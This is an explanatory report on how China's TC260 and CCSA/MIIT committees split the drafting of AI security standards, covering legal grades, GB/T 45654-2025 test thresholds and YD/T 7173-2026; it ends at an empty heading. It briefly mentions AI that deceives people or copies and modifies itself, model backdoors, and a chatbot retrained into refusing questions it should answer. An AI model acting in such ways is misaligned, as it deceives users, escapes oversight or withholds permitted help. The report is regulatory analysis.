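# How the China Communications Standards Association and TC260 divide the work on AI security standards

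## The two bodies, the ministries above them and the grades of Chinese standard

China has both national and industry standards for AI security. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) drafts national standards, many of which support the rules of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI. The China Communications Standards Association (CCSA), whose members include telecoms operators, equipment makers, internet companies and research institutes, organizes the drafting of industry standards for communications. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) approves and publishes these industry standards. Since December 2024, CCSA has shared its AI work with the ministry's own committee, MIIT/TC1.

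By law, a company that builds or deploys an AI model in China must follow mandatory national standards, which neither TC260 nor CCSA has the power to issue. Most of the standards the two bodies write are formally voluntary. How voluntary they are in practice depends on their grade and on how regulators and companies use them.

### Four grades that matter

The grades come from the 1988 Standardization Law, which the legislature rewrote in 2017. NPC Observer, a site that tracks Chinese legislation, lists the 2017 revision as the current text on its page *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China*. Overlap between standards was one reason for the rewrite. In *关于《中华人民共和国标准化法（修订草案）》的说明*, the official explanation of the draft, Tian Shihong (2017), then head of the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), told legislators that too many agencies were writing mandatory standards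 and that the results overlapped and contradicted one another. Tian also complained that the government wrote too many standards itself and left associations and companies too little room.

Article 2 of the NPC Standing Committee's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) lists five kinds of standard: national, industry, local, association and enterprise. National standards are either mandatory or recommended. Local standards, which provinces and some cities write, and enterprise standards, which companies write for themselves, play no part in how TC260 and CCSA divide the work. The four grades that matter here are mandatory national, recommended national, industry and association standards. SAC issues recommended national standards together with its parent agency, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR).

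| Grade | Prefix | Who issues it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard | GB | The State Council, or a body it authorizes | Everyone must comply |
| Recommended national standard | GB/T | SAMR and SAC | Voluntary; the state encourages adoption |
| Industry standard | YD/T for communications | The ministry in charge; for communications, MIIT | Voluntary, with rare exceptions |
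| Association standard | T/CCSA for CCSA's own | The association | Members agree to adopt it, or anyone may do so voluntarily |

Mandatory standards, in the first row, differ greatly from the rest. Nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails one. A company that does so bears civil liability and faces penalties under the product quality, consumer protection and import inspection laws. The authorities also enter the violation in its credit record and can prosecute if it amounts to a crime.

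The ministry responsible for the subject proposes a mandatory standard, organizes the drafting, collects comments and runs the technical review. It may hand the drafting and review to a technical committee such as TC260. SAC decides whether the project may start and gives the standard its number. The State Council then approves the text or authorizes another body to approve it. SAMR's *强制性国家标准管理办法* (2020), the measures on mandatory national standards, also require each standard to have a clearly identified supervising department that can act against violations under an existing law, regulation or departmental rule. The CAC is the obvious candidate to supervise a mandatory AI standard, though the procedure doesn't prevent MIIT from proposing one in its own field.

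The other three grades are weaker, but a company can bind itself to them. Under Article 27, it must publish the numbers and titles of the standards it applies, and its products and services must then meet them. If they do not, the company faces civil liability under Article 36. A developer that declares conformity with a YD/T standard on model security therefore takes on an obligation it could have avoided by making no declaration. TC260 also issues technical documents in its own name, including TC260-003 on generative AI services. These fall outside the five kinds of standard in Article 2, and any force they have comes from the regulators who use them.

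### One word for safety and security

"Security" in the names of these standards translates 安全 (*anquan*), which also means safety. The opening article of the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国标准化法* (Standardization Law, 2017) uses the word three times, for life and property, the nation, and the environment. The English translation uses "safety", "security" and "safety", in that order.

Translators of AI documents face the same choice and make it differently. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, refers to TC260's draft "AI Safety Standards System". SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standardization for European standards bodies, refers to TC260's working group on "AI Security". *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS),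 uses both words with a slash between them. The subject is broad. The generative AI standard described in the IAPS paper includes tests for bias, for privacy violations and for political control over what a model produces, and the risk framework that Sheehan and Singer discuss extends to biological weapons and loss of human control.

This breadth affects the division of labor because two ministries can use the same word to cover the same subject. The plan for MIIT/TC1, which CCSA's *工信部拟筹建人工智能标准化技术委员会* (2025) reproduces, groups risk prevention, technology ethics, data security and information security under 安全 governance. Much of that also falls within TC260's remit.

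### When a ministry may write an industry standard

Article 12 of the law lets ministries write industry standards where no recommended national standard exists and an industry needs uniform requirements across the country. The ministries then file these standards with SAC. On a plain reading, national standards take priority and industry standards fill the gaps.

SAMR's *行业标准管理办法* (2023), the measures on industry standards that took effect on 1 June 2024, repeat the ban on industry standards where a recommended national standard exists. They extend the ban to general requirements for products and services and to requirements that cross departments or industries. Before opening a project, a ministry must check for conflicts, and it must refuse the project if a recommended national standard, or a plan for a relevant standard, already exists. It must also withdraw an industry standard once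 a corresponding national standard takes effect.

Applied literally, these provisions would leave CCSA and MIIT a fairly small part of AI security. A chatbot or general-purpose language model serves every industry, so a general security requirement for such models looks like a cross-industry matter, which the measures reserve for national standards. SAMR's *国家标准管理办法* (2022), the parallel measures on national standards, support this reading by allowing national standards to cover general test methods, important products and systems, and requirements that lead the industries concerned. An industry standard would then be appropriate for something narrower, such as the security of AI inside a telecoms network.

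In practice the rule is less strict, for two reasons. First, the measures do not define how close two standards must be before one counts as already covering the other, and a test method and a management guide for the same model can both pass as separate subjects. Second, the ministry that wants the standard carries out the check itself. SAMR and SAC step in only after publication. SAMR inspects samples of industry standards and can demand an explanation, set a deadline for correction and finally announce that a standard is void. If standards overlap and the ministry does not act, SAC organizes talks, and any dispute the talks do not resolve goes to a coordination mechanism under the State Council.

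Under the measures, ministries such as MIIT should also not add a new industry committee in a specialist field where an existing national technical committee can meet the industry's needs. MIIT founded its AI committee about six months after the measures took effect. Presumably the ministry judged that the national committees, including TC260, did not meet its needs, but the provision may also carry little weight.

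### CCSA: an association that drafts for a ministry

Until 1997 the government planned, funded, drafted, reviewed and published telecoms standards, and its own research institutes led the work. Zhao (2018), in *China Communication Standards Association (CCSA)*, a training presentation from the association, calls this the "monopoly period". Companies and institutes set up CCSA on 18 December 2002 to give businesses the main role in standards work. SAC consented and the Ministry of Information Industry, MIIT's predecessor, approved, according to CCSA's *2013 年协会年度报告* (2014), its annual report for 2013. CCSA is legally a non-profit association, and its highest authority is its members' assembly.

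The procedure that replaced the monopoly has four steps. CCSA draws up a yearly plan of projects, the government (MIIT, for YD/T standards) approves the plan, CCSA drafts the standards, and the government approves and publishes them. Zhao explains that CCSA owns the documents it creates, while a government authority owns the copyright in the standards it releases. *Trends in Standardization Activities in China* (2015), an article in the technical journal of the Japanese telecoms company NTT, calls CCSA "the sole organization in charge of standardization" in Chinese telecommunications. That fairly describes CCSA's role in organizing the drafting, but the government held the power to approve standards.

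Association standards are the only grade CCSA can publish without the ministry. In July 2015 SAC chose CCSA as one of 39 organizations to try out association standards, and CCSA had issued 146 of them by the end of 2017. It prepared far more industry standards than association standards, at least in the years with good figures. In 2013 MIIT published 388 communications standards that CCSA had prepared, compared with 34 association standards and 5 national standards.

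Those five national standards fall under a second line of authority. The organization chart in CCSA's report for that year puts MIIT above the association for industry standards and SAC above it for national ones, through national committee number 485. So CCSA has long had its own narrow route to national standards.

Only organizations can join CCSA, which had 488 full members at the end of 2017. Manufacturers made up about three quarters of the whole membership, internet and information service companies 7% and telecoms operators under 3%. Technical committees draft the standards. In 2018 the committee on the internet and its applications covered AI, together with cloud computing and big data, while a separate committee on network and information security had working groups for wired networks, wireless networks, security management and security infrastructure. CCSA now also has a committee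 for AI, TC602, which works alongside MIIT/TC1, according to SESEC's *CCSA/TC602 and MIIT/TC1 Deepen Collaboration for AI Standards and its Applications* (2025).

The ministry also has influence through personal ties. CCSA's chairman, Wen Ku, headed two MIIT departments before moving to the association, as Wen told 3GPP, the international partnership that writes mobile network standards, in an interview. The speakers at the association's annual meeting in January 2026 included an MIIT vice minister, an SAMR official and a former vice minister, Xi Guohua, who spoke as chair of CCSA's strategic committee, according to SESEC's *CCSA Sets Key Work Directions for 2026* (2026).

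### TC260 and its three masters

TC260, in full SAC/TC260, is formally a committee of SAC. Like CCSA, it drafts and reviews standards but does not issue them; its finished national standards go to SAMR and SAC. By April 2026 it had more than 400 published national standards and over 80 in development. It works through groups on subjects such as cryptography, data security and, since spring 2026, AI security. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) reports that this newest group, WG9, has 89 member organizations, including the China subsidiaries of Microsoft and Siemens.

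TC260's chair and secretariat come from two other agencies. The agenda that SESEC (2026) published for the committee's March 2026 meetings in Zhuhai lists Wang Jingtao as deputy director of the CAC and chairman of TC260. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), an MIIT institute, runs the secretariat.

A scheme for labeling the security of home cameras shows how the CAC, MIIT and the standards administration work together. In November 2025 the CAC published draft rules for a cybersecurity label on internet-connected products. In March 2026 CESI, the MIIT institute that serves as TC260's secretariat, released for comment a practice guide with the requirements for testing cameras for the label. A few weeks later a TC260 working group took up a proposal to turn the guide into a national standard, which SAMR and SAC would issue.

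This arrangement explains why good sources place TC260 in different parts of the government. Sheehan and Singer describe it as an organization "under the CAC", while IAPS calls it "a committee within China's official national standards body", which means SAC. Both are right. IAPS gives the formal position, which is the one to use for working out who can issue a standard. Sheehan and Singer are writing about a framework for AI risks whose drafting the CAC guided, and their description is more useful for understanding why and when TC260 takes up a subject.

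MIIT approves YD/T standards, while SAMR and SAC issue GB/T standards and the CAC holds the chair of TC260, the committee that drafts the security ones. The organizations below them are not split so clearly between MIIT on one side and the CAC and SAC on the other. CESI, an MIIT institute, handles TC260's daily business, and CCSA has a link to SAC. It is harder to say how much influence MIIT gains through CESI. A secretariat circulates drafts and arranges meetings, which can shape a text, but the CAC proposed the mandatory standard for AI agents discussed at the Zhuhai meetings.

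## National standards: from TC260-003 to mandatory rules

TC260's main text on AI sets security requirements for generative AI services offered to the public, such as chatbots and image generators. The committee published a first draft in October 2023 and the finished technical document, TC260-003, in February 2024. It then reworked the document into a national standard, publishing a draft in May 2024. The final version, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, has translated all four versions.

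### Four versions of one text

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) already contained most of the later system: a list of 31 risks, banks of test questions and nearly all the pass marks that the final standard uses. Before applying to the regulator to put a service online (called filing), a provider had to assess the service against every item. It also had to keep a blacklist of bad data sources, and it could not build on a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that other services adapt) unless the regulator had that model on file. Some requirements were unrealistic, such as the rule that generated content must contain no errors.

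TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 29 February 2024) softened that rule into a duty to reduce errors by technical means. It replaced the blacklist with checks on each source before and after collection. It also added requirements for providers to assess the supply chain for their chips, software and computing power, with a focus on whether supplies would continue, and to pay attention to long-term risks. These risks were AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and the use of generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

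The October draft did not mention long-term risks. TC260-003 did, but gave them little practical weight, because the passage is in chapter 4 and providers' assessments cover only chapters 5 to 8. A provider could therefore file a complete report without addressing deception or self-replication.

TC260 removed the passage on long-term risks less than three months later. The draft national standard of 17 May 2024, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), omits both that passage and the rule on foundation models. It also moves the risk list and all the tests into appendices "for reference". No version includes a reason for these changes. TC260 may have removed the long-term risks because TC260-003 contained no test for them.

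The final standard, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued on 25 April 2025, also drops the chip supply chain. It puts the most important pass mark, 90% for the model's answers, back into the main text. New clauses require providers to inspect models for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and, for models that run on a user's own device, to keep safety logs and push updates. The assessment appendix has grown the most and now takes up more than half of the document. It gives a method, an expected result and a pass rule for each group of requirements.

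### What a provider has to check

In all four versions, the 31 risks fall into five classes. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", from inciting the overthrow of the state to pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of individual rights such as privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers from services in sensitive fields such as medical information and psychological counseling.

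The first 29 of these risks define the "illegal and unhealthy information" that a provider must keep out of its training data. The provider samples each source before and after collecting from it, and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is of this kind. It then filters everything it has collected.

The provider builds a keyword library for filtering and a bank of test questions. The library needs at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political and public-order risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The question bank covers all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each of the political, public-order and discrimination risks and 20 for each of the others. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the provider must add at least 870 more to reach the required total of 2,000.

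Two further banks, each with at least 500 questions, test when the model refuses to answer. One contains questions it should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer. The second bank covers subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a model can't pass by refusing every question about Chinese politics.

| Check | GB/T 45654-2025 | TC260-003 |
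|---|---|---|
| Illegal and unhealthy content in a data source | At most 5% | Same |
| Acceptable items in a manual sample of training data | At least 96% of 4,000 or more items, for each type of data (text, images and so on) | At least 96% of 4,000 or more items from the whole set |
| Acceptable items in an automated sample of training data | At least 98%, from 10% or more of each type of data | At least 98%, from 10% or more of the whole set |
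| Keyword library | 10,000 or more, updated weekly | Same |
| Test question bank | 2,000 or more, updated monthly | Same |
| Acceptable answers | At least 90% in a manual and in an automated sample, each of 1,000 or more questions | At least 90% in three such samples: manual, keyword and classifier |
| Refusal of questions the model should refuse | At least 95% of 300 or more | Same |
| Refusal of questions the model should answer | At most 5% of 300 or more | Same |

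The October 2023 draft has the same figures as TC260-003 but sets no schedule for updates. The sizes of the keyword library and question bank are less binding than the pass marks. In TC260-003 they are recommendations that do not affect the overall result, and in the national standard they appear in the reference appendix.

### A worked example

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot by the method in GB/T 45654-2025. It draws 1,000 questions at random from its bank, puts them to the model and has staff read the answers. Staff must read the model's raw output, so a filter that catches bad answers later doesn't improve the result. They find at least one of the 31 risks in 70 answers, which leaves 93% acceptable. The company then runs a second sample of 1,000 through keyword and classifier tools, which flag 120 answers and leave 88% acceptable. The company fails because both samples must reach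 90%.

The company retrains the model and scores 95% and 92%. Next it draws 300 questions from each of the two refusal banks. The model refuses 290 of the questions it should refuse, above the minimum of 285. But the retraining has made it too cautious, and it also refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer. The limit is 15, so the result for output safety is still "non-compliant". To pass, the company must reduce these unnecessary refusals, and its written rules and its labels on generated images and videos must also comply.

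A weakness of the test is that the company writes the questions itself, and the standard sets their number and subjects but not their difficulty. Chance also affects the result near the threshold, so a model whose true rate is exactly 90% would pass any one sample of 1,000 about half the time.

Under TC260-003, a provider that failed an item recorded that it did not conform, gave the reasons and described its plan to meet the requirement. Its overall result was then "partially met". If the company had done the assessment in-house, at least three people in positions of responsibility, including its legal representative, had to sign the report. The national standard has no overall grade, so the effect of a failed item on a filing depends on the authority that handles the filing.

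### How a voluntary text gains force

Neither document is legally binding by itself. Their force comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms, as SESEC's *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Security Standards in China* (2024) explains.

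Article 17 of the Interim Measures does not specify what a good assessment looks like. TC260 did so in TC260-003, which it wrote to support the Measures. It told providers to follow the document's assessment chapter when they file, and offered the text to the authorities as a reference for judging a service. The introduction to GB/T 45654-2025 addresses the same group of services as Article 17 and lists filing among the standard's uses. Under TC260-003, a provider could still depart from the text, but it had to explain its alternative in detail and prove that it was equally safe, so most companies would presumably find it easier to follow the text.

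SESEC also matches TC260's standards on training data, data annotation and the labeling of AI-generated content to Articles 7, 8 and 12 of the Measures, respectively. In December 2024 SESEC thought that standards written for the Measures were very likely to become mandatory. So far the labeling standard, GB 45438-2025, has become mandatory, but the basic requirements were published in April 2025 as a recommended standard. Regulators may have seen little need for a mandatory version because the filing system already requires the most influential services to undergo an assessment.

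The text is weaker outside the filing system. Ma Yufei (2026), a legal researcher at Renmin University of China, writes in *拟人化互动服务的技术标准与法律法规如何衔接* that courts usually treat recommended standards as a guide to a company's duty of care, not as the duty itself. In the introduction to its translation of the final standard, CSET also questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

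### From one standard to a program

TC260 has since planned a family of AI standards around its AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks and countermeasures that it first published in September 2024. The first version separates risks in the technology (models and algorithms, data, and systems) from risks in its use (network, physical, cognitive and ethical).

The draft AI Security Standards System V1.0 matches standards to these seven kinds of risk. According to SESEC (2025), TC260 took comments on it from 26 January to 21 February 2025. By then, the committee had published 12 recommended national standards on AI security, one technical document and three implementation guidelines. Another mandatory standard, six recommended ones and a guideline were in progress. The plan allows technical documents to become national standards later, as TC260-003 did.

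The Framework has changed every year. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng explains that version 2.0 (2025) added indirect effects such as job losses, and that version 3.0 focuses more on AI agents and AI in physical machines. The Framework also covers dangers like those TC260 cut from its generative AI standard, such as biological weapons.

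TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the CAC guided the work and that its data and technology center helped write the framework. The new version ties the strength of safety measures to the grade of risk. It also combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC center, told CNR that China still lacks routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. GB/T 45654-2025 already requires checks for backdoors, so Wang's comment suggests that China has set requirements it cannot yet routinely test.

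The Framework is voluntary. Wen expects that regulators may nevertheless use it as a benchmark, much as they use the generative AI requirements.

WG9, the AI security group, now does much of this work. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. SESEC reports that the group took up eight new proposals and five existing drafts at its first meeting, in spring 2026. Two of the projects it considered were for mandatory standards, one on AI agents and the other on human-like AI services. WG9 held its third full meeting of the year on 18 July. A week later, Sina's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026) reported that AI security standards for six fields would soon go out for public comment.

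Within TC260, WG9 shares the subject with the data security group, WG8, which has proposals on how agents process data and on the personal information of AI users. The second proposal would let users opt out of training on their data in four clicks or fewer, a limit that dates from the October 2023 draft.

### Human-like AI services

In December 2025 the CAC published draft measures on "anthropomorphic interactive services", meaning AI companions that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. TC260 planned to develop a mandatory standard in parallel so that its technical rules would match the regulation. The CAC issued the final measures in April 2026, when the standard was still a proposal, and the drafters now have to revise their text heavily. WG9's leaders expect the standard to be approved for publication in April 2027, according to SESEC.

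The measures, which the CAC wrote with four other government bodies, took effect on 15 July 2026. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) lists providers' main duties as detecting emotional distress, stepping in during a crisis and reminding users who have chatted for more than two hours without a break. Customer service, office, education and research tools are exempt. The measures also forbid providers from flattering users excessively or leading them into dependence, and again provide for security assessments and algorithm filing, according to *Economic Information Daily*'s *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026). Fan Kefeng, a deputy head of CESI, told the newspaper that supporting standards were still needed.

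Ma wrote in late November that the labeling standard was still the only mandatory one that applied to these services. Providers have therefore had to obey the measures since July without an official technical minimum, and on WG9's timetable they will not get one until next spring at the earliest.

The proposal has two levels, basic and enhanced. Participants in the April discussions disagreed about whether two levels were enough, and about how to prevent users from relying too much on AI, let them delete a chatbot's memories, and protect children.

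Ma considers measurement a harder problem. There is no accepted way to measure "excessive" flattery. Hours of use, exchanges per day, the share of emotional words and late-night use are indirect signs, so drafters tend to fall back on procedures such as time reminders and night-time limits. The method of GB/T 45654-2025 would not help much. A reviewer can read 1,000 separate answers and mark the bad ones, but dependence on a companion builds up over months of conversation in which each answer may be harmless.

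TC260 may not be the only body writing standards in this field. On 2 December 2026 MIIT proposed its own mandatory national standard on the ethics of humanoid robots, which would also forbid inducing emotional dependence, according to Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026).

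## Industry standards: what CCSA and MIIT's own committee do

MIIT must approve a communications industry standard twice, first as a project and then as a finished text. In between, committees of companies and research institutes write it. CCSA used to provide those committees for AI. Since December 2024, MIIT has had its own AI committee, MIIT/TC1, which is probably in charge of the ministry's new AI risk management standard, YD/T 7173-2026.

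### From proposal to publication

A YD/T standard starts in CCSA's yearly plan. The association's Technical Management Committee approves the year's priority fields and subjects, according to a presentation on its structure (CCSA, 2015). MIIT then approves projects in batches. Its first batch of 2021 had 174 communications standards in 13 fields, including AI and network data security, according to SESEC. All but eight were new.

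Each project goes to a working group, where one organization leads the drafting. In AI security this is often the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an MIIT research institute. The lead drafter circulates a draft to the other members and revises it in response to their objections. After the revised text passes review, it goes to MIIT for approval. The ministry then numbers and publishes the standard and sets its effective date.

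MIIT also publishes standards in batches, and AI security is a small part of them. The January 2026 list, *142项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表*, consists mostly of standards for optical fiber, routers and mobile networks. Four of the 142 titles mention artificial intelligence, and only the last entry, YD/T 7073-2026, is specifically about AI security. It defines terms for the security of AI itself, the secondary risks AI creates and the security of AI applications.

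The process can take more than a year. A method for testing embodied AI (AI that controls a robot or another physical machine) has a project number from 2024 and was still waiting for publication at the end of December 2025.

### The AI terminal draft

CAICT's terminal laboratory, for example, wrote a draft on the security of AI terminals, meaning phones and other devices that run AI. At the comment stage, the draft went before the terminal working group of CCSA's TC11, the committee for mobile internet applications and devices, at a meeting in Yichang on 15 April 2026 hosted by the video company Kuaishou.

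The draft covers four areas: the AI model, agents, the environment in which they run, and data. Some requirements are basic ones for any such device, while others address problems that arise when the model runs on the device instead of a company's servers. For instance, a phone may adjust its model to the owner's habits, so the draft sets rules for this local fine-tuning. It also requires identity checks and access controls for agents, and requires the chips that speed up AI calculations to be isolated from the rest of the system. Other requirements cover data protection, from collection to deletion, and the content the device generates.

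In its account of the meeting, CAICT names eleven companies whose experts commented. They include Apple and Samsung, the Chinese phone makers Honor, OPPO and vivo, the equipment maker ZTE, and the internet companies Tencent, Douyin and Ant. Foreign companies can therefore influence a draft industry standard, at least in this working group.

The comments were mainly about five things:

- how to define the terms;
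- whether the requirements leave room for different technical designs;
- how to balance security against ease of use;
- which company is responsible for which security function;
- how the draft fits with other standards.

CAICT doesn't record who took which side, but companies would have reason to care. A rule that prescribes one way of isolating an AI chip favors manufacturers whose chips already work that way. Assigning responsibility is even harder. If a phone assistant orders and pays for a taxi, the job of checking that the owner agreed to the payment could fall to the phone maker, the operating system developer, the taxi app company or the model supplier. A phone maker and an app company would probably disagree about who should check.

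The concern about other standards was also practical. Two weeks after the meeting, SAMR's *中华人民共和国国家标准公告 2026年第19号* (2026) announced 16 national guidance documents, the first of which is a framework for grading the intelligence of AI terminals. Grading a device's intelligence is different from securing it, but manufacturers will want both texts to use the same definitions.

CAICT leads the drafting of the requirements for AI terminals and also plans to develop a system for testing and evaluating the terminals. Its account ends with contact details for companies interested in evaluation. CAICT therefore expects to test products as well, which gives it an interest in requirements that a laboratory can check.

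### Which committee does what

TC11 is one of several CCSA committees whose work involves AI security. The association's main AI committee, TC602, dates from March 2018 and has worked on both new AI technology and security governance. It is a "standards promotion committee", tasked with doing preliminary research on standards and building cooperation between industries such as telecoms, finance and car making.

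CCSA also has a TC1, for the internet and its applications, which is easy to confuse with MIIT/TC1. CCSA's TC1 was still meeting in October 2025, when it held a session on internal controls and audits of IT systems, according to CCSA's newsletter (CCSA, 2025).

| Committee | Belongs to | Work related to AI security |
|---|---|---|
| TC1, internet and applications | CCSA | Covered AI, cloud computing and big data in 2018 |
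| Network and information security committee | CCSA | Security of wired and wireless networks, security management and infrastructure |
| TC11, mobile applications and terminals | CCSA | Security of AI phones and other devices |
| TC602, AI | CCSA | Preliminary research and cooperation between industries |
| MIIT/TC1, AI | MIIT | Writing and revising industry standards |

Data security has its own series of industry standards. The list *23项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表* (2025) includes YD/T 3802-2025, which sets requirements for protecting telecoms data throughout its life cycle, according to how sensitive the data are. It replaces a 2020 version. The list also includes a guide to identifying "important data" on connected-vehicle platforms and a standard on protecting minors online, which goes well beyond network security to cover content and addiction as well as data.

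### What changed with MIIT/TC1

MIIT/TC1 is the ministry's first specialized standards committee. In its work plan, *2025年工业和信息化标准工作要点* (2025), the ministry has since called for at least five new standards bodies for emerging and future industries, and for more than 1,800 industry standards across all the fields it oversees. There it treats managing standards as part of managing an industry, which helps explain why MIIT wanted a committee under its direct control.

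The scope in the committee's founding plan takes in nearly the whole of AI:

- common standards, such as terms, test methods and reference architectures;
- datasets, hardware and software platforms;
- large models, both general and for particular industries;
- the management of AI applications;
- security governance, from risk prevention to information security.

The plan puts the secretariat at CAICT, which also funds it and provides its working conditions. The plan gives priority to common standards for large models and lists trustworthy governance and ethics among the key subjects. The committee is also supposed to take part in writing international standards, help turn international standards into Chinese ones, and train companies to apply the committee's own standards.

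MIIT's committee grew quickly. By its second plenary meeting, on 31 December 2025, it had more than 800 member organizations and eight working groups, according to SESEC. By comparison, the whole of CCSA had 488 full members at the end of 2017. SESEC also reports that 88 of the committee's standards had passed review in a working group, 52 were waiting for the ministry's approval, 18 were under research and 22 were awaiting final approval. These groups may overlap. MIIT approves each standard twice, so the 52 could be projects waiting to start and the 22 could be finished texts. None of the four figures counts published standards, so they mostly measure a first year of preparation.

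At the same meeting, the committee released an AI agent that checks draft standards for missing parts and lists corrections. In July, the committee had published a guide to the standards it wants on AI security governance in industry and information technology, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). MIIT's side thus has its own plan for AI security standards, which came a few months after TC260's draft.

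CCSA is still active in the field. TC602 and MIIT/TC1 held their meetings together on 17 and 18 July 2025, and CCSA's chairman, Wen Ku, told the participants that the two committees had a "clear division of responsibilities" and coordinated their preliminary review of standards. SESEC's summary of his remarks doesn't explain the division, but its descriptions of the two committees suggest that TC602 handles early research and contacts with other industries, while MIIT/TC1 writes and revises industry standards.

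That would be a sensible arrangement, but it does not explain why the AI terminal draft went to TC11, which is neither of the two. It is also unclear who decides when a subject has left the research stage. A precise rule is probably less necessary because the same people and institutes work on both sides. Wen is an adviser to MIIT/TC1, and CAICT hosts that committee's secretariat while also leading drafts inside CCSA.

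### YD/T 7173-2026 on managing AI risks

The best example of this track's work is YD/T 7173-2026, which covers the capabilities a company needs to manage the risks of its AI systems. CAICT drafted it with 22 universities, research institutes and technology companies. MIIT approved it in July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 November 2026.

While GB/T 45654-2025, TC260's standard for generative AI, tests model output, YD/T 7173-2026 sets requirements for the internal structure, procedures and technical protection of organizations that develop or use AI. CAICT's report on AI governance gives some reasons for this approach. Developers find it hard to turn the general principles of international frameworks into daily practice, and in large companies AI security often belongs to a single department that cannot get the others to cooperate.

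The departments that develop or apply an AI system identify its risks using a checklist that matches sources of risk to controls. Under application services, for example, the checklist includes failing to explain a model's limits, spreading false content without a label and processing personal information without consent. The departments then grade each risk as severe, high, medium or low by how much damage it could do. An unacceptable risk counts as a "hidden danger" (隐患), which can be major, moderate or general. The standard also provides for an assessment report and a report on the response.

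Yicai's *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度* (2026) describes a low risk, the bottom of the scale, as a small financial loss or limited damage to an organization's reputation. A severe risk, the top of the scale, would stop an organization's key business, leak critical data, cause serious damage to property or ruin its reputation. A bank could probably grade the risk as low if its chatbot quoted the wrong fee to a few customers, but the risk would be severe if the chatbot could expose the bank's critical data.

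Both descriptions measure harm to organizations. TC260's list of 31 risks, by contrast, starts with political content and includes discrimination and individual rights. CAICT's report does recommend that companies also assess effects on individuals, society and the state, though it says some of these are difficult to estimate. Its example is AI in biological and chemical weapons, where nobody can calculate the probability well.

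The standard requires controls for eight qualities: reliability, controllability, security, fairness, transparency, explainability, privacy protection and accountability. Yicai explains three of them in some detail:

- For reliability, a system needs a value alignment mechanism, meaning some method of keeping its output in line with its intended purpose and with ethical norms.
- For transparency, it must mark generated content with visible and hidden labels or watermarks.
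- For accountability, the company must introduce model audits that independently verify how the system runs and what it produces, and there must be a channel for outside supervision.

"Value alignment mechanism" is such a broad term that two companies could meet the requirement in very different ways, which makes it much harder to check than the labels.

CCSA and MIIT/TC1 both use the YD/T prefix, so the responsible body (归口) can't be determined from it. For example, the embodied AI test method that MIIT/TC1 announced as a forthcoming standard has a YD project number. Yicai names CAICT as the standard's lead drafter and MIIT as the approving authority, but doesn't name a responsible body. MIIT/TC1 seems more likely than CCSA because risk prevention is in its scope, CAICT runs its secretariat, and the standard's title begins with "AI" and "security governance", the subject of the committee's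 July 2025 guide. This isn't proof, however, since the AI terminal draft has a similar title and went through CCSA.

### What happens to a company that ignores it

A company that ignores YD/T 7173-2026 faces no penalty for that alone, because industry standards are voluntary, with rare exceptions. SAMR's measures on industry standards also bar these standards from setting rules on licensing, certification or registration, and from giving an authority supervisory powers, so the channel for outside supervision in YD/T 7173-2026 can't give MIIT the power to inspect a company's AI systems.

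The company may still break other rules through the same conduct. GB 45438-2025 requires labels on generated content and the law on personal information applies, whatever the industry standard says. A company that publicly declares that it follows the standard must keep to it, as with any voluntary standard. Customers could also write the standard into their contracts, which would matter most to suppliers of banks and hospitals.

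Industry standards often spread through voluntary tests. CAICT has already tested companies using the embodied AI method. Six companies completed the first round, which covered nine real-world scenarios and seven types of machine. CCSA and CAICT are also testing against YD/T 6116.1-2024, a standard for connecting the computing power of different providers, and CCSA has invited members to sign up through its newsletter. For YD/T 7173-2026, CAICT plans trials in fields such as finance and medicine. A good result may help a company win customers, and if enough competitors have one, companies without one are at a disadvantage.

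### CCSA's route to national standards

CCSA can also work on national standards through its link to SAC, national committee number 485. Its 2015 organization chart lists another committee, TC 543, as new, and judging by its number, it also appears to belong to the national series. MIIT does not have the final say on national standards, and CCSA used this route sparingly, at least in 2013. The route suits subjects that clearly belong to communications. For a general AI security standard, CCSA would presumably have to explain why TC260 should not do the work.

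## Where the tracks overlap and what coordinates them

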